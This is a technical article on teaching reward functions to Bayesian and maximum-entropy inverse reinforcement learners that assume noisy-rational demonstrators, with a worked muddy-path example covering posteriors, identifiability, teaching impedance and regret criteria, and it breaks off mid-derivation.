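# Teaching rewards to Bayesian and maximum-entropy learners that assume noisy-rational demonstrators

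## The learner, the demonstrator it assumes, and the teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A learner watches someone drive a car or set a table and looks for a reward function that makes sense of the behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores situations by how good they are. The approach suits tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

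In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward function chooses demonstrations so that the learner will infer it. The best demonstrations depend on how the learner interprets behaviour, so the teacher needs a model of the learner. The learner, in turn, has a model of the demonstrator. The two best-known algorithms, Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assume a noisy-rational demonstrator, which usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one. Because such a demonstrator might do anything, no demonstration rules out a reward, and the teacher can only shift the learner's probabilities towards the right one.

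### Decision processes and linear rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of landing in each state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A trajectory, ξ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as a route through a town.

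Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for R, and the learner usually knows everything else about the process. To keep the search manageable, most of this literature follows Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

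R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of a state (muddy or dry, motorway or side street) and w lists their weights, which the learner does not know. Without discounting, the reward of a whole trajectory is w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) holds the feature counts, the total of each feature along the trajectory. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a taxi route by 22 such counts, which gave the miles driven on each category of road and the number of turns of each type. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a linear reward loses little generality, because the features can be complicated functions of the state. The list of features does have to be right, because a learner whose list omits mud cannot learn that mud matters.

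Even with the right features, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. If every weight is zero, all behaviour is optimal, and multiplying all the weights by ten changes no optimal choice. Other differences between rewards do change what an agent should do, but Gleave and Toyer point out that this may happen only in states the demonstrations never visit. Much of the value of teaching comes from the teacher's ability to choose demonstrations that visit those states.

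### Two ways to model a demonstrator who slips

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the demonstrator one action at a time. In the notation used here, the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s is

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the demonstrator always picks an optimal action. With β = 1, an action worth one unit more than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth five units more is about 148 times as likely. Big mistakes are therefore much rarer than small ones. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, which lets the learner multiply the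 probabilities of the separate actions. This is the action form of the model, and it remains a common default: *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the standard one.

Ziebart and colleagues instead assign a probability to each complete trajectory. In a deterministic world, where every action has a single certain result,

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′ that the demonstrator could have taken from the same start. Ziebart and colleagues write no β, which amounts to setting it to 1. In this trajectory form, as in the action form, β and w appear only as a product. A learner cannot tell a careful demonstrator with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences unless something else fixes the scale.

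The two forms differ in which options the demonstrator chooses between. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two points. Path 3 splits off at the first junction, while paths 1 and 2 share a stretch of road and fork later. The trajectory form gives each path a probability of one third. The action form gives path 3 one half and the other two a quarter each, because the demonstrator first chooses between two equally good roads and then, on one of them, chooses again. Under the action form, the probabilities change for the return journey, although the paths are the same.

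For a teacher the most useful property of the trajectory form is how little of the data it needs. Suppose the learner sees n independent demonstrations from one start state in a deterministic world. Multiplying their probabilities gives

P(ξ₁, …, ξₙ | w) = exp(β w · [φ(ξ₁) + … + φ(ξₙ)]) / Z(w)ⁿ

The learner uses only the number of demonstrations, their starting point and their summed feature counts. Two sets that match on all three teach the same thing, even if their routes differ.

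The action form has no such shortcut. In the three-path example, suppose paths 1 and 3 have identical feature counts and path 2 has different ones. Under the trajectory form, a learner gains the same information from path 1 as from path 3. Under the action form, the shared road is worth as much as the better of paths 1 and 2, and a demonstrator who takes path 1 must also choose it over path 2 at the fork. The probability of path 1 divided by the probability of path 3 is then 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the absolute difference in reward between paths 1 and 2. This ratio is one half for weights that make paths 1 and 2 equally good, and it approaches 1 for weights that set them far apart. A learner who sees path 1 therefore leans more towards weights with a large gap than a learner who sees path 3, despite the identical feature counts. For this learner, the teacher has to keep track of which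 choices the demonstrator faced along the way.

Gleave and Toyer's tutorial shows where the two forms differ. It uses a step-by-step model in which the value of a state is a soft maximum over its actions, log Σ exp Q, instead of the value of the best action. This describes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising. The log-probability of each action is then its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the current state. In a deterministic world, the soft Q-value is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state, so when the learner sums the log-probabilities along a trajectory, the intermediate state values cancel. This leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, which is the trajectory form. Ramachandran and Amir's action form lacks this cancellation because Q* assumes optimal actions after the current step. Some recent work combines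 elements of both. For example, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) writes the likelihood action by action, as exp(βQ), but computes Q with the soft recursion.

When actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the trajectory form by the transition probabilities, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give an example where this fails. A long, safe path always reaches a state worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. The adjusted formula treats the agent as able to choose the good outcome for a small fixed penalty of log 2, so it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut if the discount factor is low enough. Maximum causal entropy, a later refinement by Ziebart, avoids this error by conditioning each action only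 on what has already happened. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still builds on it. The simplification to summed feature counts holds for the plain trajectory form in deterministic worlds, such as the one in the worked example below.

Ziebart and colleagues tested which form describes people better by fitting both to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and predicting routes they had held back. The most likely route under the trajectory form overlapped with the true route for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% under the action form. The gap was clearer in the average log-probability of the drivers' actual routes, which was −6.85 under the trajectory form and −7.91 under the action form. The trajectory form did better on both measures, but this is only one dataset, and the researchers had limited the candidate routes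 to reasonably good ones. The comparison also tests how well each form describes demonstrators, whereas a teacher has to work with whatever the learner believes about demonstrators, even if it is false.

### The muddy-path example

A walker can take one of three routes home. Route A has 4 steps and crosses 2 muddy cells, route B has 5 steps and crosses 1, and route C has 8 steps and stays dry. The reward is

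reward = −(steps) − w × (muddy cells)

The learner knows that each step has a reward of −1, which fixes the scale, but does not know the mud penalty w. The candidates are w = 0 (mud does not matter), w = 2 and w = 4. With β = 1, the route probabilities are as follows.

| Route | Steps | Muddy cells | Probability if w = 0 | Probability if w = 2 | Probability if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.721 | 0.212 | 0.013 |
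| B | 5 | 1 | 0.265 | 0.576 | 0.265 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.212 | 0.721 |

We can check the middle column by setting w = 2. The rewards are −4 − 2×2 = −8 for A, −5 − 2×1 = −7 for B, and −8 for C. The exponentials are e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.000335 for A and C and e⁻⁷ ≈ 0.000912 for B, which add up to about 0.001583. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.576 for B and 0.212 each for A and C. The action form and the trajectory form agree here because the walker chooses a whole route at the start.

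Each column describes one kind of walker and sums to 1, up to rounding. The learner compares probabilities along a row, because it has seen a route and has to infer which w would have made that route likely. Route A is the best choice when w = 0, B when w = 2 and C when w = 4, and each has its highest probability under the weight that makes it best. Route B is equally likely under w = 0 and w = 4, so seeing it doesn't help the learner decide between those two weights.

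### Learners that reason from noisy demonstrations

A Bayesian reward learner begins with a prior, P(w), over the possible rewards and updates it after seeing a set of demonstrations D:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / Σ_w′ P(D | w′) P(w′)

The sum in the denominator becomes an integral when w can take any value. Suppose the learner gives the three mud penalties equal prior probability and watches the walker take route B once. The likelihoods 0.265, 0.576 and 0.265 sum to 1.107, so the learner assigns probability 0.52 to w = 2 and 0.24 to each of the others. The prior can also encode knowledge about the kind of problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution where most states probably matter little, and a distribution with peaks at both extremes for planning problems in which a few goal states stand out. If the learner has to act, it can follow the best policy for the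 average of the possible rewards, weighted by their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy minimises the expected loss under the posterior.

Their derivation gathers the denominators of the action probabilities into a single normalising constant, which can mislead a teacher who copies it, because those denominators depend on the reward and so differ from one hypothesis to the next. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) keeps them in the likelihood and cancels only the transition probabilities, which are the same for every reward. The denominators matter because the evidence in a demonstration lies largely in the options the demonstrator didn't take. In the muddy path example, route C never touches mud, so its reward is −8 whatever w is, and the numerator e⁻⁸ is identical in all three columns. A learner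 who dropped the denominators would conclude that a long dry detour gives no evidence about mud. With them, C is more than fifty times as likely under w = 4 as under w = 0, because the walker passed up two shorter routes.

The maximum-entropy learner works from averages. It computes the mean feature counts of the m demonstrations it has seen, φ̃ = (1/m) Σᵢ φ(ξᵢ), and looks for weights whose trajectory distribution reproduces them:

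Σ_ξ P(ξ | w) φ(ξ) = φ̃

Abbeel and Ng gave the original reason for matching feature counts. When the reward is linear, two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward under every possible w, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's counts does as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true weights. But many distributions over trajectories match those counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. In a deterministic world, this distribution has exactly the trajectory form above.

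The learner then fits the weights by maximum likelihood. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. If the demonstrator crossed less mud than expected, the learner raises the mud penalty, and it stops when the counts match. In the muddy-path example the step cost is already known, so only the mud count needs matching. The expected number of muddy cells is 1.71 under w = 0, 1.00 under w = 2 and 0.29 under w = 4. A learner that sees route B once, with its single muddy cell, therefore settles on w = 2.

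That answer is also the most probable one for the Bayesian learner. The two always agree in this way when the Bayesian learner uses the trajectory form and a flat prior over all values of w. The maximum-entropy learner keeps only this single estimate, while the Bayesian learner keeps the whole distribution, which shows how weak the evidence from one walk is. Computing the distribution takes a lot of computation, since with the action form the learner must in general solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had shown Bayesian methods only on relatively simple problems, while maximum-entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots. Bajgar and colleagues have since reached continuous state spaces by running the inference over Q-values and deriving the rewards from them, which takes less computation than deriving Q-values from rewards.

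Both learners differ from the hard-rational learner, which assumes that every demonstration is exactly optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and Brown and Niekum use that set as the learner's state of knowledge. With linear rewards, each demonstrated action a in state s imposes the inequality w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every alternative b, where μ(s, a) is the expected feature counts after taking a in s and behaving optimally afterwards. The learner keeps the weights that satisfy all of these inequalities. On the muddy path, route A leaves w ≤ 1, route B leaves 1 ≤ w ≤ 3, and route C leaves w ≥ 3. One demonstration of B singles out w = 2 among the three candidates, and repeating it adds no information. If a walker takes A one day and C the next, no reward fits both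 demonstrations.

### What the teacher knows and may choose

The teacher knows the target reward, w\*, and the learner does not. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds the same asymmetry into a game in which a human observes the reward parameters and a robot has only a prior distribution over them, which both players know. In the standard version of the teaching problem, the teacher also knows the learner's likelihood, including β and whether it takes the action form or the trajectory form. From the prior and the likelihood, the teacher can calculate in advance what a Bayesian learner would believe after any demonstration. If the target is w = 4, for instance, the teacher can calculate that a single walk along route C would raise the learner's probability for that hypothesis from one third to 0.76.

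The teacher first chooses where a demonstration starts. The start state determines which alternatives the demonstrator could have taken, and so which rewards the demonstration can tell apart. If every route home crossed the same amount of mud, the walker's choice among them would have the same probability under each candidate w, so it would reveal nothing about w. In Brown and Niekum's grid of six white and grey cells, a hard-rational learner can infer from an optimal path starting in one cell that grey is no better than white, but cannot rule out that the two are equal. An optimal path from the top right corner reveals as much as the entire optimal policy would. The method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose where the next demonstration starts to reduce its own uncertainty, but it has to choose without knowing the true reward, which the teacher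 knows.

The other choice is the trajectory, and researchers differ on how much freedom to give the teacher. Brown and Niekum allow only trajectories that are optimal under the target reward, which suits a hard-rational learner because it would draw false conclusions from anything else. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, let the teacher pick any trajectory up to a maximum length that is not too improbable for someone simply doing the task. Their teacher favours a trajectory in proportion to the probability that the learner would then give the true reward, raised to a power α. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows it increasingly picks the most convincing trajectory. The wider choice makes sense with a noisy-rational learner, which can attribute an inefficient step to noise.

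The teacher cannot change how the learner interprets demonstrations. In their standard forms, the Bayesian and maximum-entropy learners are both literal learners, meaning that they treat demonstrations as independent samples of someone doing the task for its own sake. A teacher selects demonstrations deliberately, and Brown and Niekum note that human teachers do not sample at random from good behaviour either. Because a literal learner does not account for this selection, the teacher can predict its conclusions with the formulas above, even though the assumption behind them no longer holds.

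## Choosing what counts as successful teaching

The obvious goal for the teacher is a learner who is certain of the target reward. A learner that assumes a noisy-rational demonstrator never gets there. In the trajectory form, the probability of a route is an exponential divided by a finite sum of exponentials, so at any finite β it is above zero under every candidate reward. The action form has the same property for each action. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these positive numbers, and a reward that starts with some probability keeps some after any finite set of demonstrations. For a finite list of candidates and n demonstrations, the target's posterior probability is

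P(w\* | D) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{w≠w\*} [P(w) / P(w\*)] × Πᵢ [P(ξᵢ | w) / P(ξᵢ | w\*)])

Every term in the sum is positive, so the target's probability stays below 1. On the muddy path, with a target of w = 2, route B is 0.461 times as likely under each wrong weight as under the right one. With equal priors, showing B n times therefore gives the target a probability of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.461ⁿ), which is 0.52 after one showing and 0.999 after ten. Brown and Niekum prove that the likelihood of a reward under which the demonstrated action is suboptimal goes to zero only as β goes to infinity, so their guarantees for teaching a Bayesian learner assume error-free demonstrations.

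### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

More demonstrations do not remove all of the learner's uncertainty. For example, they cannot separate β from the scale of w. Suppose the muddy-path learner knows neither β nor the cost of a step. A walker with step cost 1, mud penalty 2 and β = 1 takes each route exactly as often as a walker with step cost 2, mud penalty 4 and β = ½. From any number of walks, the learner can recover only the ratio of the two weights, which is the number of extra steps worth taking to avoid one muddy cell.

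In the example as first defined, the known step cost of 1 is enough to recover β as well. For any w, P(B) / √(P(A) P(C)) = exp(β). With w = 2, this ratio is 0.576 / 0.212 ≈ 2.72, so β = 1.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity among competing players and adds that assuming the wrong level of randomness biases the scale of the recovered rewards. A separate calibration phase can determine the scale. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the experimenter gives a person a known reward function, collects feedback under it and picks the β that makes this feedback most likely. The paper acknowledges choosing this method for simplicity over real-world practicality. If the learner instead assumes a fixed β, as in the standard teaching problem, that assumption determines the scale whether or not it is true.

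The ambiguity is much worse if the demonstrator's consistency may vary from choice to choice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses people who compare pairs of options, where each pair has its own attention multiplier (in effect, its own β) and a default leaning towards one option. For any candidate reward, some set of multipliers and defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so neither a prior nor more comparisons of the same kind can recover the reward from the data. These results concern comparisons, but a learner of demonstrations also depends on assuming a single β.

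Even with β known, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a walker gains 3 points on reaching a bridge and loses 3 on leaving it. The total for every route home is unchanged, so the route probabilities are unchanged too. The general version of this trick, called potential shaping, picks any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

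where s′ is the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a short proof that this changes nothing in the soft-maximum model. Let Q be the soft Q-values under r. Under r̃, the values Q(s, a) + Φ(s) satisfy the soft recursion, because the Φ(s′) that enters through the next state's value cancels the one that the new reward subtracts. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, it multiplies all the exponentials by one factor, which drops out of the choice probabilities. The converse also holds: two rewards on states and actions that give the same soft-optimal behaviour must differ by such a term.

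This leaves one free number per state. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), for any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any value function, exactly one reward yields both. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the action form has the same shaping ambiguity. They also find a second ambiguity when the reward may depend on the next state, because moving reward between possible next states does not change behaviour if each action's expected reward stays the same.

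A learner with few features can confuse fewer rewards with one another. It can mix up two weight vectors only if the difference between them leaves behaviour unchanged, as a change in the step cost would if every route home had the same length. Because the expectation in the shaping term depends on the transition probabilities, two rewards that produce the same behaviour in the teaching environment may still produce different behaviour where actions have different results. Skalse and Abate report from earlier work that demonstrations from several environments help the learner tell such rewards apart.

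These equivalent rewards limit the posterior probability of the target. If E is the set of rewards that give the demonstrations the same probabilities as the target does, P(w\* | D) cannot exceed P(w\*) / P(E). If the target has one equivalent with the same prior probability, its posterior probability cannot exceed one half, however many demonstrations the teacher gives. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that unique identification is often unnecessary, since all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. In such cases the teacher should treat all of E as the target.

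### Posterior probability and the price of a demonstration

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, defines optimal teaching as minimising the sum of two quantities: a loss, which measures how far the learner ends up from the target, and the teaching effort. For a Bayesian learner he takes the loss to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from complete certainty in the target to the learner's posterior. This reduces to the negative log posterior of the target. He calls the resulting total the teaching impedance:

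TI(D) = −log P(w\* | D) + effort(D)

A lower loss is better. The teacher knows w\* and searches over demonstrations, whereas the usual problem is to find the most probable parameter for fixed data. If w is continuous, P(w\* | D) is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative.

Before any teaching, the loss on the muddy path is −log(1/3) ≈ 1.10. Showing B once, twice or three times reduces it to 0.65, 0.35 or 0.18. If each demonstration adds 0.2 in effort, the impedance is 1.10 with no teaching and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.78 after one, two and three showings, so the teacher should show B twice. If each adds 0.5, even the first showing reduces the loss by less than the effort it adds, so the best choice is to teach nothing.

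Zhu finds the same result in two examples. In one, a learner must decide which of two bell curves generated the data, and the teacher may use only numbers between −d and d. Each example can shift the log-odds by at most d, so the teacher repeats the most extreme permitted value. With a cost of c per example, the best number of repetitions is (1/d) log(d/c − 1), which falls to zero once c reaches half of d. Similarly, a single trajectory can shift the log-odds of a noisy-rational learner choosing between two rewards by only a limited amount.

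His other example involves a learner estimating the mean of a bell curve with known variance σ². The learner's prior for the mean has variance σ₀², and the best number of examples is 1/(2c) − σ²/σ₀². This is negative when σ₀² < 2cσ², in which case the teacher should give no examples. The prior is then so narrow that a few examples would hardly move it, and enough examples to move it would cost too much. Not teaching can also be optimal when the learner is already close to the right answer. If the muddy-path learner already gave w = 2 probability 0.9, the remaining loss would be about 0.105, so no demonstration that cost more than that would be worth giving.

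The effort term can also change which examples the teacher picks. Zhu teaches a learner the probabilities of three outcomes, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, starting from a prior that favours the first. When examples require no effort, his algorithm chooses more than 3,000 of them in nearly the true proportions, enough to overwhelm the prior. When each example adds 0.3 to the effort term, it chooses ten, split 0, 2 and 8, with an impedance of 2.65. Ten examples in the true proportions have a higher impedance, 4.51, because they do less to offset the learner's prior. At the same effort per example, the set of more than 3,000 has an impedance of 956.25.

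A teacher's effort can be measured in demonstrations or in steps. Brown and Niekum count either trajectories or single state-action pairs, and they note that a teacher could give dangerous ones more weight. On the muddy path, showing A and C once each crosses two muddy cells in total, as does showing B twice, and all four walks have the same start. A trajectory-form learner therefore draws the same conclusion from either pair. If effort is measured in steps, the teacher should prefer showing B twice, which takes 10 steps, to showing A and C, which takes 12.

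Instead of trading belief against effort, a teacher can set a minimum for belief:

minimise effort(D) subject to P(w\* | D) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the probability that the teacher is willing to leave on wrong rewards. The teacher can give no demonstrations only if the prior already meets the threshold. If the ceiling P(w\*) / P(E) is below 1 − δ, the problem has no solution unless the teacher replaces w\* with the whole equivalence set. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how quickly the log-odds grow, which the next section derives.

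### The teaching dimension as the noise-free case

Goldman and Kearns's classical theory of teaching assumes that labels have no noise. A concept is a rule that labels every example + or −, and the learner discards each concept that disagrees with a label. The teaching dimension TD(c\*) is the smallest number of labelled examples that leaves only the target concept c\*. Zhu derives the teaching dimension as a special case of teaching impedance.

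Give the learner a finite class C of concepts with equal priors. Let the probability of example x with label y under concept c be P(x) if c assigns that label and zero otherwise. All concepts that agree with the teaching set D then have the same likelihood, and all others have none. If k(D) concepts survive, including the target, the posterior of the target is 1 / k(D). With a price γ per example, the impedance becomes

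log k(D) + γ |D|

A set D that identifies the target has k(D) = 1, so its objective value is γ|D|, and the smallest such value is γ TD(c\*). Any other set leaves at least two concepts and has a value of at least log 2. If γ TD(c\*) < log 2, the minimizer therefore identifies the target with as few examples as possible. Zhu states the condition as γ < 1/TD(c\*), which is equivalent if the logarithm has base 2. Since the teacher may not know the teaching dimension in advance, he suggests γ ≤ 1/|C|, which is small enough in base 2 or with natural logarithms.

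Noisy-rational demonstrators approach this case as β grows. After one showing of B on the muddy path, the learner gives w = 2 probability 0.52 at β = 1, 0.987 at β = 5 and 0.9999 at β = 10. In the limit, one demonstration is enough, as it is for the hard-rational learner. The two learners can still differ when a reward makes several options equally good. With w = 1, routes A and B tie, so even a perfectly optimal walker takes B only half the time. A Bayesian learner at infinite β would then favor w = 2 over w = 1 by two to one after one showing of B, while the hard-rational learner would accept both weights equally.

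### Making the target the learner's best guess

A teacher might settle for making the correct reward the learner's most probable one. Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study a learner that returns the hypothesis with the highest prior times likelihood (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, hypothesis) and gives no answer if there is a tie. With equal priors, this becomes the maximum-likelihood, or MLE, learner. Judging the learner by its best guess suits a maximum-entropy learner, which keeps only a maximum-likelihood estimate. On the muddy path, showing A, B or C once makes w = 0, 2 or 4, respectively, the best guess.

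Simon and Telle define the MAP teaching dimension of a learner as the largest number of observations a teacher needs to teach it any one hypothesis. They ask how low this number can go with the best possible priors and likelihoods. Each hypothesis needs its own teaching set, because the learner gives one answer per set, and the set must be possible under that hypothesis. So the teaching dimension is at least the smallest d for which every hypothesis can be paired with a different set of at most d observations that is possible under it. Their main theorem is that some learner attains this bound exactly when the learner treats observations as independent draws with repetition allowed. Their proof sets the likelihood of each observation under a hypothesis to its frequency in that hypothesis's teaching set.

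For noisy-rational demonstrators, every trajectory is possible under every reward, so the bound comes from counting the possible sets of demonstrations. With three routes there are 4 sets of at most one demonstration, including the empty set, and 10 sets of at most two, allowing repeats. A MAP learner with ten candidate penalties must need at least two demonstrations for some of them. The muddy-path learner needs more than the bound because it cannot tell A and C together from B twice. That leaves nine distinguishable sets, so two demonstrations are too few for at least one of the ten candidates. The likelihoods of a noisy-rational learner follow from the rewards and β, whereas Simon and Telle's optimum lets them vary freely. Simon and Telle leave open which parameter choices count as natural.

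Priors matter because they can let a learner identify a concept from no observations, which an MLE learner cannot do. If each concept labels examples 0 or 1, the best MLE learner needs at most one observation more than the best MAP learner in every setting for which Simon and Telle prove their result. For a given set of likelihoods, though, the gap can be large. Their example has m objects and m + 1 concepts, where one concept picks out no object and each of the others picks out a single object. With equal priors and likelihoods, teaching "none" takes all m labelled examples, since each missing example leaves an alternative. If "none" has a slightly higher prior, it takes no examples, and each of the others still takes one. For such binary classes, Simon and Telle also show that the best learner needs no more examples than the VC dimension, a standard measure of the richness of a class, and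 that a computer can find this number of examples in polynomial time. These last results do not carry over directly to noisy demonstrations, where no observation excludes a concept.

A hypothesis can be unteachable even when every observation is possible under every hypothesis. Simon and Telle construct examples with three hypotheses in which one never becomes the best guess if the learner assumes sampling without repetition, although two or three observations teach it under other assumptions. The Bayesian reward learner assumes independent demonstrations and avoids this problem when the list of candidate rewards is finite. If the teacher shows each trajectory about as often as a noisy-rational demonstrator with the target reward would, the average log-odds per demonstration in favour of the target over any rival approach a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is positive unless the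 rival implies identical behaviour, so with enough demonstrations the target overtakes every rival that implies different behaviour, as long as its prior probability is positive. The argument requires that the teacher be allowed to show suboptimal trajectories.

Requiring only that the learner's best guess be right is a weak standard. After one showing of B, the muddy-path learner guesses correctly but still gives the other two weights a combined probability of 0.48. A single walk along A would then change its best guess to w = 0, which it would give probability 0.60. Simon and Telle acknowledge that their learner may change its answer after observations that support the old one, and they defend this as legitimate when its probabilities reflect facts about the world.

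### Judging the learner by its behaviour

If the learner has to act, the teacher may care about its decisions more than its beliefs. Let V_w(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under w, let π\* be the optimal policy for the target, and let π_D be the policy that the learner follows after the demonstrations. The regret is

Regret(D) = V_w\*(π\*) − V_w\*(π_D)

With a linear reward, this equals w\* · (μ_π\* − μ_π_D), where μ_π is the expected feature counts of policy π. Brown and Niekum define the teaching problem as finding the least effort that keeps this loss at or below ε. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (2019) uses a strict version, in which the learned and target rewards must have the same optimal policy.

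The regret depends on how the learner turns its posterior into a policy. A Bayesian learner can act optimally for the average reward or, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes, for the most probable reward weights. It could also act on one reward drawn at random from its posterior, and the teacher would then average the regret over the draws.

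Regret does not measure errors that leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose the true mud penalty is 1.5, so B is the best route with a reward of −6.5. A learner who believes the penalty is 2 also takes B and has zero regret. Repeated showings of B would favour the wrong value, because B has probability 0.576 under w = 2 and 0.547 under w = 1.5. But if the learner later has to choose between three muddy cells and a detour of five extra steps, it takes the detour, although the mud penalty would have totalled only 4.5, and loses half a unit of reward. A regret criterion is therefore only as good as the teacher's list of places where the learner will act. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning for imitation, where the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's intentions as long as they help the learner to imitate, from using it to understand what someone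 wants, where accuracy about the preferences is crucial.

The learner cannot compute its own regret because it does not know the target. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot estimates its worst-case loss by sampling rewards from its posterior, computing how much its current policy would lose under each, and taking a high quantile of those losses, such as the 95th percentile. It asks for a demonstration in the state where this quantile is highest and stops once the highest value falls below a chosen safety threshold. The teacher of such a learner must satisfy the learner's criterion as well as its own. After one showing of B, the muddy-path walker already takes the best route, but it would lose one unit under either of the other weights, which together have probability 0.48. Its 95th-percentile loss is therefore 1, so with a threshold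 of 0.5 it would keep asking for demonstrations.

### The criteria on the muddy path

The table applies several criteria to one demonstration of each route, with equal priors, β = 1 and a target of w = 2. The regret column is for a learner that plans with its average estimate of the mud penalty and chooses among the same three routes home.

| Demonstration | Probability that w = 2 | Probability that w is not 0 | Most probable w | Regret |
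|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 | tie | 0 |
| A | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.76 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

If the teacher wants the learner to infer the exact weight, B is the best single demonstration because it gives the true weight the highest posterior and makes it the learner's best guess. If the teacher only wants to minimize regret, no demonstration is needed, because the average of 0, 2 and 4 is already 2 and the untaught learner takes B. But B does reduce regret for a learner that instead draws a weight at random from its posterior. That learner's expected regret is 0.67 before teaching, 0.48 after B and 0.78 after A or C.

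If the learner only has to know that mud matters, perhaps because someone will set the exact penalty later, the teacher adds up the posterior probabilities of all acceptable rewards, here w = 2 and w = 4. Showing C once raises this sum to 0.99, compared with 0.76 for B, because a walker who did not mind mud would almost never take an eight-step route. Most of the sum for C comes from the wrong penalty, w = 4, which ends up with probability 0.76. C is also one unit worse than B for a walker whose true penalty is 2.

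Penalizing effort does not make B the best choice again. If each step adds a penalty and the teacher may give at most one demonstration, C has the lowest impedance for this coarser goal until the penalty reaches about 0.049 per step. Above that, giving no demonstration is best.

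## How many demonstrations are needed

The number of demonstrations a teacher needs depends on how far each one shifts the learner's odds. For any rival reward w, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(w\* | D) / P(w | D)] = log [P(w\*) / P(w)] + Σᵢ log [P(ξᵢ | w\*) / P(ξᵢ | w)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the target against the rival. Each demonstration adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the rival, and the order of the demonstrations does not matter. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

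With a single rival, a probability of 0.99 for the target means odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.6 nats. Each further factor of ten in the odds requires another 2.3 nats, and a learner whose prior favours the rival by 9 to 1 needs 2.2 nats to reach even odds.

### Sampled and chosen demonstrations

Suppose the muddy-path learner considers only w = 0 and w = 2, with equal priors and β = 1, and the target is w = 2. The table shows how much each route adds to the target's log-odds. The last column is for the rival w = 4, which is considered later.

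| Route | Probability if w = 2 | Gain over w = 0 | Gain over w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.212 | −1.225 | 2.775 |
| B | 0.576 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.212 | 2.775 | −1.225 |
| Average of sampled walks | | 0.775 | 0.775 |

If the teacher makes no choice and simply walks home as a noisy-rational demonstrator with w = 2 would, the gain varies from walk to walk. Its expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's distribution over trajectories to the rival's:

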